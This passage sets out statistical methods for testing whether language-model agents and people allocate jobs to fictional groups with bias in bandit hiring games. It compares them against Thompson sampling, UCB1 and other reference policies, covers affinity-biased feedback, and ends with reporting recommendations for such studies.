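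A sufficiently lopsided run is unusual under Thompson sampling too. The most-picked group gets at least 25 picks in 26 percent of Thompson sampling runs and at least 32 in 5 percent. If the researcher suspected a preference for Tufas before the run began, the relevant figures are a quarter as large. Tufas get at least 21 picks in 12.5 percent of runs and at least 32 in 1.3 percent.

The urn model gives exact answers only when nobody fails, so the reference distribution for the hiring games, where the success rate is 0.9, has to come from simulation. Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulated games per condition, which is too few to measure rare outcomes because only two or three would fall in the top 5 percent. A computer can simulate a 40-round game 100,000 times in seconds, so there is little reason to run only 50.

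### Testing for favourite names, then for concentration

Telling a preference for a name from a lucky start takes many runs and two steps.

The researcher first averages each group's picks over all the runs. With four equal groups and 40 rounds, a lasting departure from an average of ten picks shows a label preference. This step needs no reference policy. The researcher can take each run's four totals, reassign them to the four names at random, and recompute the averages. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far the averages differ from ten when names make no difference.

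The number of runs needed to detect a gap depends on how much an agent's allocations vary from run to run. If they vary as much as Thompson sampling's do when every pick succeeds, one group's total has a standard deviation of 8.1 picks. Its average over 30 runs, the number Wu and colleagues used for each model and prompt, can then stray three picks from ten by chance. It would take about 130 runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that Tufas average 12 picks. If the agent's allocations vary only as much as random assignment, about 15 runs would be enough.

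Averages can also hide a preference. If a model rotates through the groups but always starts with Tufa, every group still averages ten jobs, so the researcher should also count how often each group is picked first. A model that favours Tufas as doctors and Wekis as janitors may also give each group ten jobs. In a game with several classes of job, the researcher therefore needs a separate average for each pairing of group and class.

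People pose a different problem because each participant usually plays once. If one person likes the sound of "Tufa" and another likes "Weki", their preferences cancel in the averages and look like chance variation, so this step detects only preferences that many participants share.

The second step is to compare how concentrated the agent's runs are with how concentrated Thompson sampling's runs are, ignoring which group is the favourite. When every pick succeeds, the favourite in a Thompson sampling run gets 21.4 picks on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Over 30 runs, the average should fall within about two picks of 21.4. An agent whose favourites average 25 picks over 30 runs is therefore more concentrated than Thompson sampling, although a single run with 25 would be little evidence of this. The researcher can also count extreme runs. Thompson sampling would give some group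 32 or more picks in one or two runs out of 30, and six or more such runs would occur in fewer than 1 percent of experiments.

The averages may agree even if the distributions differ. Bai and colleagues' participants matched Thompson sampling's average score, but their scores varied far more. Plotting both distributions is easy and would reveal this.

Average picks by group name and concentration within runs both need checking, because neither can replace the other. Suppose an agent always picks a Tufa first and then follows Thompson sampling. If every pick succeeds, Tufas average 16.6 picks and each other group averages 7.8, because the first success makes another Tufa pick more likely before any other group has been tried. Yet the agent's runs are exactly as concentrated as those of ordinary Thompson sampling, which also has to pick some group first. The preference for Tufas therefore shows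 up only in the averages by name. Those averages can't be used to judge concentration, since they can be equal across groups however concentrated the individual runs are.

We can't determine the cause of a gap in concentration from its size. It helps to add a second version of the task where the groups differ, because an agent that ignores results earns fewer points there.

### The same comparison with four classes of job

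The complaint about the hiring game is that groups end up in different kinds of work. Suppose ten jobs come up in each of the four classes, every hire succeeds, and the learner keeps a separate record for each class. The entropy of one class's split among the groups is 2 bits if the split is even and 0 if one group gets all ten jobs.

Ten jobs can't be divided equally among four groups, so UCB1 gives three jobs each to two groups and two jobs each to the others, for an entropy of 1.97. Random choice gives an average entropy of 1.75. Under Thompson sampling, all 286 possible splits are equally likely, and the average entropy is 1.33.

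These figures describe concentration within a class. The amount of information that a person's group gives about their job is

information = entropy of all 40 hires among the groups − average entropy within a class

For Thompson sampling this is 1.84 − 1.33 = 0.51 bits.

The stratification index (SI) equals this information only when it weights groups by their hires, so the table also gives the unweighted average, which leaves out any group with no hires. The table includes greedy choice, which settles on the first group it tries in each class because nobody fails.

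| Learner, with a separate record for each class | Average entropy within a class | SI weighted by hires | SI as a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.97 | 0.03 or less | 0.03 or less |
| Random choice | 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Greedy choice | 0 | 1.32 | 1.49 |

The published averages were 0.84 for people and 1.39 for frontier language models. Both are higher than Thompson sampling's average on either version of the score, and Thompson sampling should score slightly lower at a success rate of 0.9. The models' average is close to that of greedy choice. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the models explored too little, at least if a learner that treats the four classes separately is the right standard.

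Greedy choice doesn't explain the highest scores. It gives each class to a single group, but it picks the group for each class independently, so two classes often go to the same group. No learner that treats the groups alike and learns each class separately can average more than 1.32 on the weighted score, however little it explores. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. To score that high, a model has to connect the classes, for instance by avoiding a group for janitors' jobs because it already favours that group for doctors' jobs, or by matching the list of groups to the list of job classes.

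A learner that generalises between classes is therefore a fairer reference for such a model, but its score depends on how it generalises. For the simulated learner in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, which generalises by status and trust, the published entropy gap implies a weighted SI of at most about 1.2. A Thompson sampler that keeps one record per group for the whole city scores only about 0.17, because the group it selects most often gets jobs of every kind. Both learners use Thompson sampling with no built-in preference among the groups. Someone who chose between them after seeing a model's score could make the same model look either ordinary or heavily biased.

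The schedule of jobs also affects the score. If the program draws a job class at random each round, the classes rarely get exactly ten jobs each. The weighted SI of random choice then rises from 0.19 to 0.25, matching the published random baseline, while the information linking group and job stays at 0.19. Wu and colleagues' proof that these two measures are equal assumes that all classes come up equally often. The reference policy should therefore run on the same schedule as the agent.

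### Settings that change the reference

A reference policy depends on its settings as well as its algorithm. Several of these settings can matter as much as the choice between Thompson sampling and UCB, but a paper might leave them to an appendix or omit them.

The reference depends on the prior. A learner that starts every group from Beta(9,1) instead of the uniform prior expects a success rate of 0.9, the true rate in the hiring games. When every pick succeeds, its picks follow the same odds as draws from an urn that starts with nine balls of each colour instead of one, so adding a ball after a success changes the odds much less. After a first success, the chance of picking the same group again is 0.27 instead of 0.40. Some group gets more than half of the 40 picks in 3 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent under the uniform prior.

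A pessimistic prior raises the chance of repeating a successful first pick. If every group starts from Beta(1,9), with a mean of 0.1, that chance is 0.50. None of these priors favours any group, but they differ in what the learner expects of people in general. A recruiter who has reason to expect good applicants should explore more evenly than uniform Thompson sampling does.

The size of the bonus has a similar effect in UCB, but only after a failure, since any positive bonus makes the policy rotate when everyone succeeds. In the earlier example where only Tufa's first pick fails, UCB1 ends the 40 rounds with 8 picks for Tufa and 11, 11 and 10 for the others, while UCB1-Tuned never returns to Tufa. At a success rate of 0.9, exactly one of the four opening picks fails in 29 percent of runs.

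Task length affects some reference policies much more than others. When every pick succeeds, some group gets more than half the picks in 49 percent of Thompson sampling's ten-round runs and 50 percent of its 40-round runs, and the figure stays at about 50 percent in longer runs. For random choice it falls from 8 percent to 0.07 percent. A short task therefore makes it harder to tell the policies apart, and a result from ten rounds doesn't carry over to 40. If the agent is told that there will be 40 rounds, the best policy for exactly 40 rounds is a useful extra reference, since Thompson sampling can't use that information. Bai and colleagues' supplement includes simulations of this policy, along with longer games and other success rates.

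Thompson sampling spreads picks more evenly across groups when feedback is delayed. If results arrive in batches of ten, as they might for a recruiter who hears back once a quarter, the first ten picks are random and lucky early results have fewer chances to influence later picks. One group's total over 40 successful picks then has a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with 8.1 when each result arrives immediately and 2.7 under random choice. If no results arrive until the end, Thompson sampling is the same as random choice. Comparing a recruiter who gets delayed feedback with a sampler that learns immediately therefore allows for more concentration than the recruiter's information could justify.

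The program also has to choose sensibly while it waits for outcomes. Kher and colleagues draw fresh numbers in every round but update an arm's accuracy only when the true outcomes arrive. If UCB1's counts are updated only when results come in, it gives one batch entirely to one group, the next batch to another, and so on. The final totals are even, but everybody hired in a given quarter belongs to the same group. Counting each pick immediately avoids this.

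Breaking UCB1's ties by list order does more harm when jobs fall into classes, because the groups listed first gain a small advantage in every class. With ten successful hires in each of four classes, UCB1 then gives Tufa and Aima three jobs in every class and Reku and Weki two. The totals are 12, 12, 8 and 8 in every run. SI is zero because every class has the same split, even though the first two groups always get 50% more jobs than the others. If an agent showed this pattern, the averages by name would count it as biased, but a reference that broke ties by list order would hide the bias because it would show the same pattern.

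### When the feedback is biased

The comparisons so far assume that a result means the same thing whichever group it comes from. This assumption holds in the hiring games because the program determines whether a hire succeeds. Real employers often have only someone's opinion of the hire, which may depend on who gives it.

Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, studied a company where each new hire joins the hiring committee. Affinity bias is the tendency to prefer people like oneself, so the more members a group has on the committee, the better its next hire looks. They model this as

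expected rating of a group = its true average × f(its share of the committee)

where f never decreases as the share grows. The true averages stay fixed, but the company sees only the ratings. Regret still counts the true values, so a policy can collect excellent ratings and do badly.

A small example shows how the stronger group can stay underrepresented. Two groups have true averages of 0.4 and 0.6, and f equals each group's share of the committee. The committee starts with 30 members from the weaker group and 10 from the stronger. The weaker group's expected rating is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the stronger group's is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Ten hires in a row from the stronger group would bring both ratings to 0.24. But a learner that hires by rating is unlikely to make those hires, and each hire from the weaker group widens the gap between the ratings.

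Faw and colleagues proved that UCB's regret can be proportional to the length of the run in a task like this, in which case the average loss per hire never shrinks to zero. They also simulated 20,000 picks with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6, varying the weaker arm's starting weight on the committee. When that weight was large, UCB usually gave the weaker arm more than half the picks. Two versions of EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that can change in any way, did the same. Even when the starting committee favoured the better arm, all three algorithms sometimes ended up favouring the weaker one.

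Knowing the exact form of the bias doesn't fully make up for it. The company could divide each rating by the group's committee weight, f, which would make the ratings correct on average. But if f equals the group's share of the committee, a 5 percent share means multiplying each rating by 20 and its variance by 400. The corrected ratings would be noisiest for the groups with the smallest shares, which the company most needs to learn about. Faw and colleagues proved that even a policy that knows the bias must incur more regret than in an ordinary bandit. When ratings are proportional to committee share, the extra factor grows roughly as the square of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic terms.

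The policy that works is close to plain rotation:

1. Hire from each remaining group in turn until all have had the same, large number of hires.
2. Compare the groups' average ratings from this stage only.
3. Drop any group that falls behind the leader by more than a set margin.
4. Halve the margin and repeat with more hires per group.

Rotation keeps the remaining groups' shares of the committee close to equal, so the bias lowers all their ratings by about the same factor, and the order of the ratings reflects the groups' true averages. The policy's regret grows only logarithmically and nearly matches the lower bound, even though the company doesn't know f or the committee's initial bias. The company does need to know the length of the run in advance, and the run has to be long. Under the published schedule, the opening stage alone takes well over a thousand hires from each group, so in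 a 40-round game the policy would rotate from start to finish.

Faw and colleagues acknowledge that their aim depends on the assumption that groups really differ, which is reasonable for skill sets but troubling for, say, ethnic groups. The committee in their model also grows without limit, unlike a real one, and they suggest that later models count only the most recent hires.

Their results don't cover equal groups, but the model raises a problem there too. UCB1 normally evens out its picks between equal groups because their averages differ only by luck. Under affinity bias, the averages also differ systematically. Suppose two groups both have a true average of 0.9 and hold 55 and 45 percent of the committee. Their expected ratings are about 0.50 and 0.41, a gap of 0.09. In an ordinary bandit with a lasting gap of only 0.05, UCB1 gives the better arm about 81 percent of 10,000 picks. Here,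 every extra pick for the favoured group also widens the gap. UCB1 therefore may not split its picks evenly when the ratings depend on earlier hires.

If an agent and a Thompson sampler learn from the same biased ratings and produce the same lopsided allocation, the agent may have no prejudice of its own, but the process as a whole is still biased. Where true outcomes exist, the researcher can run the reference once on the ratings and once on the outcomes. The difference between the two reference allocations estimates how much the ratings skew the allocation, and the difference between the agent's allocation and the ratings-based reference shows how much the agent adds. If only ratings exist, the researcher can make only the second comparison, which can't rule out bias in the process as a whole.

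### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the full record of every run, with each pick, its result, and the order in which the agent saw the groups. Readers who have only a summary score such as SI can't tell whether the same groups got the same jobs each time, or recompute the score with a different weighting. With the full record, they can also count first picks, shuffle names within runs, or try a reference policy that the original researchers didn't consider.

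The description of the reference should be complete enough for someone else to program it. It should give the prior and which jobs share a record for Thompson sampling, or the exact bonus, including any constant, and the rule for ties for UCB. For either policy, it should also state when results arrive and what information the policy receives about the length of the task. The reference should be run with the same success rates, job schedule and rewards as the agent, including any bonus for variety. The study should also report how many runs went into the reference distribution and show its spread, since a given gap from an average of 21 picks for the favourite is less unusual if most runs fall between 16 and 27 than if they all fall between 20 and 22.

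Researchers should fix these choices before they see the agent's results. If the right prior or the right way of grouping jobs is unclear, they should run several versions and report them all. Simulating Thompson sampling, UCB1, greedy choice and random choice takes almost no compute compared with the language model runs. A finding that holds against every plausible version is much stronger than one that depends on a uniform prior. If the versions disagree, researchers should show which setting changes the answer.

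The study should also state the exact formula for each score, including how it weights the groups and handles a group that gets no picks. Researchers should choose the number of runs with a calculation like the one above, based on the smallest label preference they want to detect. They should report how many points the agent and each reference earn when the groups differ.
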